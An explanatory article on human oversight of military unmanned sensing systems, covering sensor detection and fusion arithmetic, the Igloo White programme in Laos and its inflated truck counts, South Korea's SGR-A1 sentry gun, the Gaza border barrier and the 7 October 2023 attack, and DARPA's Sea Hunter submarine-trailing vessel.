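# Oversight of military unmanned systems used for sensing and tracking

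## How unmanned sensing works and what oversight means

Armed forces use unmanned systems, which are vehicles and devices with nobody aboard, to watch borders, roads, harbours and open sea. These include the unmanned surface vessel (USV), a boat or ship that sails without a crew, and the unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a robot that drives on land. The simplest is the unattended ground sensor, a fixed device that detects sound, vibration, heat or movement and reports by radio. Many of these systems are unarmed, but they send their findings to armed units, so a wrong reading can lead to a strike. Oversight here covers whatever lets a person notice such an error, stop it, or be held responsible for it afterwards.

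### Why spread sensing over many devices

The most obvious reason to use unmanned sensors is their endurance. Defense Update's *Unattended Ground Sensors* describes small, cheap devices that last for weeks or months in the field. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, lists an expendable seismic sensor that weighs 11 ounces (about 310 grams), detects people and vehicles, and runs for more than 180 days on its internal battery.

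A seismic sensor detects only movement in the ground around it, so watching a long line takes many sensors, and their price limits how many an army can buy. Some of the best public figures come from a civil agency, the US Border Patrol, which buries sensors of the same general kind. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), the patrol had more than 11,000 of them on the Canadian and Mexican borders, at about $3,500 each. The total cost at that price is roughly $39 million.

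Navies value crewless boats because they lower the risk to life and allow persistent surveillance, according to Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he said, "Today we need both quality and quantity," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A day later, the US Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and surveillance by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

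Removing the pilot can save less than expected. Ocean News points out that unmanned systems often need a large human staff, and that every operator and technician aboard a ship needs a bunk and meals. When the Border Patrol tested drones in 2004 and 2005, a single drone needed a support crew of up to 20, and officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that the drones cost more than twice as much to run as crewed aircraft.

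### From a vibration to a decision

When a person walks past a buried seismic sensor, their footsteps shake the ground, and the sensor turns the shaking into an electrical signal. Wind also shakes the ground. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Fiber-Optic Seismic Sensor for Unattended Ground Sensing* describes separating weak signals from such noise as one of the hardest problems in the design.

Detection comes next: the device needs a rule for when a signal amounts to something. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, set out a common one, the energy detector. It squares the last T readings, averages them and compares the result with a threshold τ:

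$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_t|^2 \ge \tau$$

Two probabilities describe how well this works. The detection probability, P_d, is the chance of an alarm when somebody is there, and the false-alarm probability, P_fa, is the chance of an alarm when nobody is. Raising the threshold lowers both, so for a given signal and noise level, reducing false alarms means missing more intruders.

Software then tries to classify the source as a person, an animal or a vehicle. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Target Detection and Classification Using Seismic and PIR Sensors* reports that high false-alarm rates often limit ground sensors, because onboard processing may fail to distinguish different kinds of source. Some systems therefore combine different detectors. In the design that Defense Update describes, seismic, magnetic, acoustic and infrared detectors feed one gateway, which radios an alarm to a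 monitoring point once the combined signatures verify a target.

A track is a record of one object's position and movement, built from a series of alarms that each give a place and a time. Border Patrol staff lay sensors in a "string" and use the order and timing of the alerts to estimate which way intruders are heading, how fast, and perhaps how many there are. Because a track is an inference, staff could easily mistake two groups crossing the same string a few minutes apart for one.

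Fusion combines reports from several sensors into one track or picture. A network can fuse raw readings, features extracted from them, or finished decisions. Battery-powered networks often send only the decision, a single bit, because radio transmission uses energy. If the sensors err independently and their error rates are known, the best way to combine these bits is to weight each by its sensor's reliability. A "yes" adds ln(P_d/P_fa) to the score and a "no" adds ln((1−P_d)/(1−P_fa)), where P_d is the probability of detection and P_fa is the probability of a false alarm. In an invented example, a "yes" from a good sensor with P_d of 0.9 and P_fa of 0.01 adds 4.5, while a "yes" from a poor one with P_d of 0.6 and P_fa of 0.3 adds only 0.7.

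*Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) notes that the probability of detection, P_d, is hard to measure against an intruder who does not cooperate. Designers then fall back on counting, so that the network raises an alarm when at least k of its K sensors react. If k = 1, any single sensor is enough (the OR rule), and if k = K, all of them must react (the AND rule). The choice of k affects how many intruders get through and how often soldiers respond to false alarms.

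The last steps are the display and the decision. In the Border Patrol's system, an alert automatically opened a record on a dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher radioed an agent, who went to look and reported back, and the dispatcher then closed the record. In an armed force, the person who receives the radio call may have a weapon to aim. Detection is then the start of a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

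### Unmanned, remotely operated, autonomous

The terms "unmanned," "remotely operated" and "autonomous" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. A remotely operated system has a person steering it from a distance, like the Border Patrol cameras that dispatchers turned from a keyboard. In an autonomous system, software chooses the next action.

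Ocean News describes a demonstration of autonomous boats sponsored by the US Joint Staff. Three boats from the firm MARTAC patrolled in zigzags with cameras, infrared sensors and radar. Software on each boat detected, classified and tracked vessels acting as threats. Once one boat confirmed a contact, a radio message triggered the pursuit. The boats sped up, overtook the target and held formation around it.

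Engineering alone does not settle which label fits. The company Anduril builds an armed drone, the Altius, that can fly a whole mission by itself, yet according to its chief executive in 2023 the operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to show that procedure can hold a machine well below its technical limit. (US policy keeps the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.)

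With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Border Patrol's equipment is a ground example of both. In 1999 the head of the US immigration service told Congress that a triggered sensor would make a camera turn automatically, while someone at a screen received an alert and could look. This puts a human on the loop if that person could take over the controls. The auditors found no such automatic link in any sector they visited in 2005. The dispatcher had to read the alert, turn a camera by hand and decide whether to send an agent, which put a human in the loop.

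The same distinction applies to the MARTAC boats at sea. They gave chase without waiting for approval, so a supervisor who could order them to stop would have been on the loop. If the software had kept the boats on patrol until an operator approved the intercept, that operator would have been in the loop.

Official language is looser than these definitions. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials use it anyway. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026 foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official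 replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". How much human control that ensures depends on which decisions count as critical. Turning a sensor boat towards one contact and away from another may well not count, although it affects what the commander sees later.

### Five layers of oversight

The operator is closest to the event and can dismiss an alert, call a boat back or decline to pass on a track, but needs time and a usable display to do so. At one Border Patrol centre, the auditors found a single dispatcher handling the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, with three keyboards to steer them. One person probably can't supervise that many cameras while doing two other jobs.

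Commanders exercise control through orders and rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom their units may use force. These can rule out whole classes of action in advance. For instance, a commander can close an area to the unmanned boats or require a second source before a track goes to an armed unit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the "human judgment" US policy requires is human involvement in how, when, where and why the weapon is used, not manual control of it. But an action can comply with orders and still rest on a mistake. If the software labels a fishing boat as a threat in an area where force is allowed, the rules of engagement will not protect the boat.

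Review before fielding can keep a bad design out of service. The governing US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers remotely operated armed platforms. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to pass tests in realistic conditions, and that systems subject to senior review need approval from three top officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive senior review for urgent military need. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

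Much falls outside this layer. The directive leaves out unarmed platforms, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. A memo on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed in September 2026 asks for legal reviews of weapons within ten days and spares passive sensors extensive review, since they are not weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. (A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance followed in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported.)

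Legislatures and auditors exercise oversight through funding, reporting requirements and publicity. They can end a programme or force its repair, but usually only years after the first fault. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, notify it of waivers, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Auditors tend to find more mundane problems. The 2005 border review examined a programme that had received more than $429 million and found that the agency had no figures to show that the equipment made its force more effective. More recently, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that some automated border sensors were not built for cold weather, so agents lose the sensors' data when the ground freezes in the north, FedScoop reported.

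International law forbids forces to target civilians or cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It is enforced only through the other layers of oversight, when a lawyer rejects a weapon or a commander writes the law into the rules of engagement, or after the event, through claims and prosecutions. UN talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 without producing a binding treaty, and the United States does not support a ban.

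### A false-alarm calculation

The less believable the alerts are, the less useful it is to have an operator check every one. The following example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any large sensor field.

If an army lays 500 sensors and each gives one false alarm every ten days, together they give 50 false alarms a day. If there are also five real intrusions a day and the sensors detect 90% of them, the operator sees an average of 54.5 alarms a day, of which 4.5, or about 8%, are real. At half an hour per alarm, checking them all takes about 27 patrol-hours a day. Most alarms are false even though the sensors are working properly, because intrusions are rare and there are many sensors.

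The DHS Office of Inspector General examined five days of records from three southwestern border sectors, which contained 29,710 sensor alerts, or one every 44 seconds in each sector. Staff never established the cause of 62% of them, mostly because nobody was free to look or the agent arrived too late. Of the alerts with a known cause, 92% were false and 8% were real. The match with the invented example is a coincidence.

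Suppose now that the system raises an alarm only when two neighbouring sensors react within ten minutes of each other. The sensors stand in a line, close enough for every intruder to pass two of them. A pair's false alarms coincide by chance about 0.1 × 0.1 × 20/1,440 times a day (20 minutes, because one sensor's alert may come up to ten minutes before or after the other's). Over 499 neighbouring pairs, that is 0.07 a day, or about one false alarm every two weeks. If the sensors' misses are independent, both detect the intruder 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

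| Alarm rule (invented example) | False alarms a day | Intrusions detected a day | Intrusions missed a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor covers each spot | 50 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Two cover each spot, either is enough | 50 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Two cover each spot, both must react | 0.07 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 98% |
| Same, but one false alarm in ten also trips a neighbour | 2.6 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 61% |

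The gain is large, but it has drawbacks. Missed intrusions rise from one every two days to almost one a day. The sensors must also stand about twice as close together, so the same 500 sensors guard roughly half the ground. A flat battery now disables two pairs at once, and the border sensors had no battery gauge, so staff inferred a dead battery from a missing test signal.

The last row of the table is probably the most realistic. The 98% figure depends on false alarms occurring independently at each sensor, and they do not. The border auditors noted that earthquakes, blasting and severe weather set off several sensors in an area at about the same time. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that also sets off a neighbouring sensor, the 50 single alerts contain 2.5 false pairs a day, over thirty times the number expected by chance.

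*Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* cites an alternative to plain counting in which sensors correct their decisions using those of their neighbours before the decisions are counted. In many situations, this method detected significantly more targets.

Whatever the rule, false alarms are easier to notice than missed intruders. When an alarm is false, someone goes to check and finds, for example, a deer. But if the rule requires two sensors to trip and an intruder trips only one, the operator sees no alert and cannot learn of the intruder unless the system stores single alerts and someone checks them later.

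## Ground sensor barriers: Igloo White, the Korean border and the Gaza fence

By 1966 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, no longer believed that bombing North Vietnam would keep its soldiers and supplies out of the South. That summer a group of university scientists known as the Jasons proposed a barrier. Part of it would lie in neutral Laos, along the jungle roads called the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where battery-powered sensors would detect trucks so that aircraft could bomb them. *Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed an earlier version, and that McNamara started the project before they had answered the new proposal. The Laotian part began operating in late 1967, and its code name became Igloo White.

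### Sensors, relay aircraft and a computer centre

Navy and Air Force planes dropped most of the network's roughly 20,000 sensors. The most common type was a 31-inch seismic spike that buried itself in the ground. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's sonobuoys, hung in the trees by their parachutes or stuck in the ground like darts, and picked up engines and voices. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive and work. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so planes had to return and drop new sensors.

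*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, puts the 1972 price of the cheapest seismic sensor at $619 and that of a device that detected the ignition of petrol engines at $2,997. The sensors were a small part of the total cost. Surveillance equipment, including the computers, cost $1.68 billion, and laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million. Nalty puts running costs at about $200 million a year, but elsewhere in the book he gives a total operating cost of at least $2 billion, or at least $400 million a year over five years. An early Air Force report, *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, calls the programme "exceedingly costly and complex".

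The sensors' radios were too weak to reach the base in Thailand, so aircraft circled over the trail day and night to relay the signals. Each of the first relay planes carried 17 or 18 people, and the Air Force worried about losing so many at once. It tried to replace these planes with a small remotely controlled one, the QU-22, which was expected to do the job for a fifth of the cost. But the QU-22's engine kept failing, and every operational flight had a pilot aboard.

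The signals went to Nakhon Phanom, an air base just across the Mekong from Laos, where a brigadier general commanded the roughly 400 people of Task Force Alpha. Two IBM computers held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. When a sensor reacted, the staff saw at once where it was. They had more trouble telling what had set it off, because wind, thunder, rain and frogs all caused false alarms.

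Later sensors let a monitor check seismic activity by switching on a nearby microphone and listening for trucks, Nalty writes, though Air & Space Forces Magazine maintains that only the relay crews could listen live. The sounds needed interpreting, because an acoustic sensor picked up noise from every direction and from as far as a kilometre away. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre in 1968, recalled that voices on a tape might turn out to be radio interference from an American flight line or the Saigon police. Somebody had to make sure the speakers were North Vietnamese or Lao before aircraft attacked them.

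In a ten-week trial in 1971, the engine detectors agreed with neighbouring sensors about 80% of the time. The Air Force's *Igloo White* (1971) attributes a further 8% to false alarms from weather and lightning. When staff switched on a microphone beside an engine detector that had reacted, they confirmed trucks in half the cases.

### Bombing a predicted position

Convoys kept moving while aircraft were on their way, so the centre had to predict where they would be. In special zones, three strings of sensors along a road reported a convoy's size, direction and speed. Staff calculated when the convoy would reach a point further down the road, and passed the point and time to an airborne command post. The post radioed the position to fighter-bombers fitted with loran, a radio navigation system. Two or more of these aircraft flew to the point in single file and covered the area with baseball-sized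 bomblets.

A hypothetical example shows why the bomblets needed to cover an area. If a convoy takes four minutes to travel between two sensors a kilometre apart, its speed is 15 kilometres an hour, and it should reach a point five kilometres further on in 20 minutes. But if a rough stretch slows the drivers to 12 kilometres an hour, the lead truck is still a kilometre short of that point when the bomblets fall. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Brigadier General William Evans telling reporters in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets".

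The crews who dropped those bomblets at night on a set of coordinates had little chance of seeing what they hit. Major General Alton Slay ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, the Saigon headquarters that directed the strikes. He came to doubt that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck.

Moving trucks were the targets that depended most on the sensors, and they were checked by the fewest people. At first the centre passed a possible target to the airborne command post, whose officers decided whether to send an aircraft. From November 1968, when the first of seven seasonal campaigns called Commando Hunt began, controllers near the sensor monitors could order some strikes directly. Truck parks and supply dumps would still be there the next day, so the centre sent proposals to strike them to the Seventh Air Force, and the US embassy in Laos gave any clearance the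 rules required.

### The truck count

The Air Force had no front line to measure its progress by, so it counted trucks. Its claims grew over the first three dry seasons, when the roads were passable and traffic was heaviest. The table compares figures from Air & Space Forces Magazine with Nalty's estimates. The third column applies the 75% cut that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency made to pilots' claims.

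| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 75% cut | Estimate for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 1,500 | At most 872 trucks at work in southern Laos in the preceding rainy season |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 2,500 | Fewer than 6,000 trucks a year imported by North Vietnam, 1968 to 1970 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 5,000 | About 3,375 trucks at work in southern Laos at any one time |

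If the claims in the last row were right, the Air Force hit a fleet of 3,375 trucks almost six times over in one season, and the trucks kept coming. A count larger than the fleet is possible, because crews could damage the same truck twice and North Vietnam's allies replaced losses. About half of that season's claims were for damage only, but even 10,000 destroyed trucks would be about three times the fleet. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force, later admitted that claims were at times double the total truck inventory.

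Much of the error came from the definition of a kill. The commander of one special operations wing insisted that his figures were sound because a truck counted only if it blew up or burned. But the North Vietnamese put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, and when gunfire ignited the fuel, the blaze blinded the attackers' infrared sensors and looked like a burning vehicle. They also built decoy truck parks out of wood and canvas, just visible enough from the air to seem carelessly hidden. To fool the ground sensors, they drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, because one type of sensor reacted to chemicals in sweat and urine.

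Headquarters then magnified each mistake by converting truck reports into tons of supplies. In the first campaign, analysts reduced their estimate of the supplies that had entered Laos by 2.09 tons for every truck reported destroyed and 0.52 tons for every truck reported damaged. A can of fuel burning in a wreck could therefore be counted as two tons of ammunition that would never reach South Vietnam. To estimate deaths, analysts assumed that air strikes killed 5% of the soldiers on their way south, added a likely number of deaths for each type of bomb and target, and arrived at a total of 20,723. Nalty calls this an exercise in metaphysics. Headquarters eventually stopped estimating casualties but kept the truck and cargo figures.

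In the 1969–70 season, the Air Force tried to check its crews' claims by sending two reconnaissance jets at dawn to photograph places where trucks had reportedly been hit. In the first six weeks the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 claims. Some of the others may still have been true, because the reported coordinates may have been wrong, bad weather sometimes delayed a flight by a day or more, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. The Air Force therefore left its totals unchanged. This was probably the programme's clearest failure of oversight, because a check is useless if its results can't lower the total. The headquarters that directed the strikes also kept the tally of trucks hit.

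The next season, crews of the AC-130, a transport plane converted into a gunship, tried filming their attacks. Photo interpreters could verify no more than half the hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck. One unit commander suspected that the pilots who spotted targets were reporting what their superiors wanted to hear.

The totals were also a poor test of the ground sensors. AC-130s accounted for 12,741 of the roughly 20,900 trucks first claimed in 1970–71, about 61%, and they found most of their targets with onboard equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the published data do not show how many trucks crews found through Igloo White. Even an accurate truck count would therefore not have shown McNamara's successors whether the 20,000 sensors had been worth buying.

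Estimates of the supplies that got through varied just as widely. The Seventh Air Force first reported that less than 12% of the cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 season survived. Momyer later put the figure at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had led the analysis of the war for a Pentagon research agency, thought more than two thirds of the cargo sent down the trail during the war had reached the battlefield.

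The sensors also detected traffic only on roads the Americans already knew about, so no count could reveal what they missed elsewhere. The North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road every day. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after driving the length of the trail undetected.

### Questions in the Senate

In 1970 Senator William Proxmire told the Senate that most of the members he had spoken to had not known the programme existed. He asked how much the "automated battlefield" cost, whether it would draw the country into more guerrilla wars, whether the government might use the sensors at home and threaten people's privacy, and what results it had produced in Southeast Asia. John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, promised answers, and a special panel of three senators examined the programme on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970. The committee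 published the transcript as *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971).

Honest estimates of the electronic battlefield's cost could differ by a large sum because they covered different programmes. In March 1971 a member of Congress put the total at $3.25 billion. GAO auditors replied that their figures covered only sensors, surveillance systems and related munitions that one Pentagon planning group had developed for Southeast Asia, and left out the computer systems that handled tactical data.

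The hearings also came too early to cover the worst of the counting, because the season in which 20,000 trucks were claimed had only just begun. In April 1971 the staff of a different Senate subcommittee, on foreign relations, reported that most US officials, including Air Force officers, did not take the figures seriously and discounted them by about 30%. The staff added that the latest total was far larger than the number of trucks the embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

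### The Air Force's case

Defenders of Igloo White had some solid evidence that its sensors could detect troops and vehicles. When North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, commanders diverted sensors there, and even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier project, agreed they tracked the enemy very well. General William McBride, a former head of Task Force Alpha, watched the centre during the 1970–71 season and judged that it located moving vehicles in under five minutes, about as close to real time as he expected anyone to get for ten years. The sensors could also show that a road was still open. If aircraft had bombed a crossing and sensors beyond it still detected trucks, analysts knew the enemy had built a bypass, and they sent a plane to photograph the area.

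The larger claim was that the bombing kept the war in the South small. Nalty reports Momyer's argument that North Vietnam launched no concentrated assault in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and the South was at its weakest. A shortage of supplies would explain this. The CIA had already objected to such reasoning, holding that fighting in the South was the only fair measure, that the enemy still chose when to fight, and that shortages came mostly from ground operations and poor organisation there. Hanoi may also have been waiting for the Americans to leave.

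The invasion came in March 1972. Herman Gilster, who had analysed operations for the Air Force during the war, wrote five years after the last Commando Hunt campaign that North Vietnam might have attacked because the bombing was working and its stocks in the South would soon run too low. He may have been right, but if either a quiet spring or an invasion is taken as evidence that interdiction worked, it is hard to think of an outcome that would have counted against it.

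The Air Force historian Eduard Mark offered a better defence. He compared the trucks claimed as destroyed with those North Vietnam imported and found a rough match, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Mark added that this does not prove the claims, only that they are not absurd on their face. Nalty, however, thinks Hanoi may well have bought the trucks for the coming offensive, because the biggest jump in orders came in 1971 and most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion.

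Sceptics in 1969 estimated that the enemy in South Vietnam needed only ten to fifteen truckloads a day. By 1971 Task Force Alpha thought that the 3,375 trucks worked in fifteen sectors, each passing cargo to the next, and that 50 to 60% of them drove on any given night, or roughly 110 to 135 trucks per sector. On these figures, about a tenth of one sector's traffic would have met the need. To cause real shortages, the Air Force would have had to stop some nine trucks in ten, which good sensors alone could not have done.

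### A sentry gun on the Korean border

South Korea's SGR-A1 combines a sensor and a gun in one machine, whereas in Laos several people were involved between the sensor's detection and the bombing. Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 as a stationary sentry for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. It watches for intruders by itself, but people have disagreed since 2007 about whether it can also shoot them without a human operator.

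Lawfare makes the case that Samsung's robot can fire without a human decision. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team, Myung Ho Yoo, told the professional body for electrical engineers that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Lawfare infers from "should" that the robot is able to decide. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research describes two modes, one in which a soldier fires the gun and one in which the robot does. Lawfare also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets. Samsung Techwin denies the claim, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots can carry out surveillance automatically but cannot automatically fire at what they detect.

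The inference from Yoo's remark is weak, because an engineer might use the same words to explain why he left the function out. The university report is more specific and deserves more weight. The news stories add less evidence than the same number of independent reports would, and if they all drew on the same interview or brochure, they count as one report. Both sides could also be right, for instance if a prototype had an automatic mode and the guns on the border do not.

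For oversight, whether the gun has an automatic mode matters more than the reputation of either side. If it has one, keeping a human in the loop depends on an order not to use it, and a commander can change an order in a minute, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. If nothing connects the detection software to the trigger, someone would have to rebuild the gun before it could fire on its own. Only an inspection of the firing system or a test in front of outsiders could settle this. It would also be wrong to assume that everyone on foot in the zone is an attacker, since North Korean soldiers have walked across it to defect.

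### Remote guns and watchers at Gaza

Israel planned a similar system for its border with Gaza. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) opens by describing automatic sensors that would shoot anything entering a 60-kilometre stretch of the border, but later explains that when the sensors detect something, a remote operator can authorise its destruction. The aim was to protect the border without stationing infantry along it. Rafael, the Israeli arms company that made the system, put 7.62-millimetre machine guns on towers along the fence. Observers watching the border from a command centre activate them, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*.

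This design is clearer than the Korean one. It puts an observer in the loop, and the quality of her decision depends on what the screen shows and how well she knows the ground.

When Michigan Public (2016) visited the Nahal Oz base next to Gaza, young women soldiers were watching live footage around the clock in a windowless room, under a 20-year-old commander. They saw farmers leading donkeys, a damaged house slowly getting new walls, and suspected Hamas men on motorcycles. Over months, an observer learns what an ordinary day looks like, which sensors like those used in Igloo White could not do. But the cameras could not show what was underground, and the army worried about tunnels more than anything else.

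Israel built a 40-mile barrier along the Gaza border, above and below ground, with radar, cameras, sensors and remotely controlled weapons. It cost $1.1 billion. Hamas broke through it on 7 October 2023. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports that the army and the Shin Bet security service have since concluded that their intelligence relied on technology at the expense of people.

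### How the network went blind

The attackers used cheap drones. According to Israel National News, an army investigation found that drones disabled observation systems and that the army had thought an attack from the air unlikely. Israel had reason to expect one. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, in April 2022 it had obtained a Hamas plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", that called for drones and snipers to disable the surveillance cameras under cover of rocket fire.

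Losing the cameras also made the remotely fired guns less effective. A gun with an approval step needs a working camera, a working link and a person at the other end, and it does not fire if any of these is missing. Such a weapon should fail this way, because otherwise it would fire without anyone checking. But the army then needed another defence for when the camera feeds were lost, and it had very little at Nahal Oz.

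The army's investigation found that 162 people were at the base that morning, including 81 combat soldiers, Israel Hayom (2025) reports. The base's own watchtowers were empty and their machine guns were locked in storage, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. Hamas had studied hundreds of social-media posts by soldiers and mapped the sleeping quarters, the cameras and the war room, JNS reports. A first group of 65 attackers raided the base at 06:30, and about 215 took part in all. They killed 53 soldiers and took ten people to Gaza, including seven of the women who had watched the screens. At noon they set fire to the base with 22 soldiers inside, and 15 died, according to the timeline in Israel National News.

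The towers and cameras had spared soldiers from patrolling the fence, but the operators sat about a kilometre from it, in a building marked on the enemy's map.

### What happened to the watchers' warnings

The army held a separate inquiry into the lookouts, led by Barak Cohen, a reserve colonel who had commanded the school for border defence. According to Israel National News, it found that lookouts had warned of unusual movements near the border before the attack. Their reports were properly passed up to the Gaza Division's headquarters, its intelligence officer and the regional commanders, but the senior officers failed to recognise the movements as preparations for an attack.

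Former lookouts have described worse conditions, though to a civilian commission rather than the army. Roni Lifshitz, who served at Nahal Oz until shortly before the attack, testified that the observation balloons were down for most of her time there and that cameras often broke. She was told there was no money for new ones, The Times of Israel reported. If her account is right, the army kept relying on the barrier while letting its sensors deteriorate.

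Shortly before the attack, a sergeant working as an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, wrote to senior officers that the Hamas plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American think tank.

More signs came in during the night before the attack. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officials explained them away. Intelligence staff also kept the signs from soldiers and commanders in the field, because Hamas might notice a change in behaviour and realise that Israel had a secret source. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concentrated on tunnels that night. After the assault began, he first asked the division commander about a possible tunnel, though Hamas had used none.

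Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, blames the lack of a central place for putting the reports together. In JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7*, he says intelligence came in from the Shin Bet, surveillance and other units, but no one used it to assess how the situation was changing.

An invented calculation shows how much combining warning signs can matter. Suppose a major attack happens about once in 3,000 nights, and a warning sign is three times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance of an attack to about 1 in 1,000, so an officer who dismisses it will nearly always be right. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance to about 1 in 13. If five officers each receive one sign, each can reasonably dismiss it, but an officer who receives all five should wake the base. Real signs are seldom fully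 independent, so the true chance would be lower, but the same logic applies to combining votes from several sensors.

### The count and the observer

Both headquarters judged new evidence by how well it fitted what they already believed about the enemy. The Seventh Air Force believed it was choking off traffic on the trail in Laos, so it trusted the figure of 20,000 trucks too much and blamed the photographs when only 7 kills out of 103 were confirmed. The Gaza Division did not believe that Hamas was about to mount a large attack, so it put too little trust in the people reporting unusual movements at the fence and took those movements for something else.

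When a pilot claimed a truck that was really a can of burning fuel, nobody on the American side visibly suffered, so the error could go on for years. At Gaza, dismissing the lookouts' reports would also have seemed safe until Hamas attacked, and then people died within minutes. Judging the division fairly would require knowing how many similar reports in earlier months had led to nothing. If there were hundreds, the officers' doubts are easier to understand, but the need for someone to combine the reports is greater.

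The remedies also differ. Correcting an inflated count requires an outside assessor with the power to lower it. The intelligence agencies' 75% cut was a poor substitute because the figure was arbitrary and would have been just as wrong in a season when the pilots counted honestly. For a lookout's warning to be useful, an officer must be obliged to answer it and have a response that is easy enough to order on a doubtful report. At Nahal Oz, officers could have put soldiers in the empty watchtowers and taken the machine guns out of storage. If no attack had come, the soldiers would have lost some sleep.

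## Sea Hunter and Seahawk: ships built to follow submarines without a crew

In 2010 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on an unmanned ship that would follow a diesel-electric submarine across an ocean for weeks. Unlike the sensors in Laos and the cameras at Gaza, which stayed in place, it would move with its target. Diesel-electric submarines run on batteries under water and make very little noise. Many navies can afford them, and following one with a destroyer ties up a far more expensive ship.

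The programme was called Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV). DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011) asked for a vessel that could keep a "continuous overt trail of threat submarines". The trail was to be overt because a captain who knows he is being followed also knows he can't surprise anyone. The prototype carried no weapons, so any attack would have to come from other ships and aircraft.

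### What changed when the crew went

DARPA told designers to assume that nobody would step aboard while the ship was operating. A crewed ship needs bunks, a galley, fresh water, passageways and reserve buoyancy, the extra watertight volume that keeps a damaged ship afloat. DARPA's *ACTUV* explains that relaxing these requirements should allow a ship with more propulsive power than a diesel-electric submarine at a fraction of the submarine's size and cost. DARPA had a price of $20 million per vessel in mind, according to its *Wanted* (2015).

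The contractor SAIC, which became Leidos in 2013, won a three-year, $58 million contract to design, build and test the ship, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NREC Will Help Develop Autonomous Submarine-Tracking Vessel*. DARPA christened the ship Sea Hunter in April 2016. It is a trimaran about 130 feet (40 metres) long, with a narrow hull and an outrigger on each side. The finished ship was less radical than the original idea. DARPA (2016) said that people could enter the interior for maintenance but that it could not support a permanent crew. During early trials, the ship had a removable control station that let someone aboard take over.

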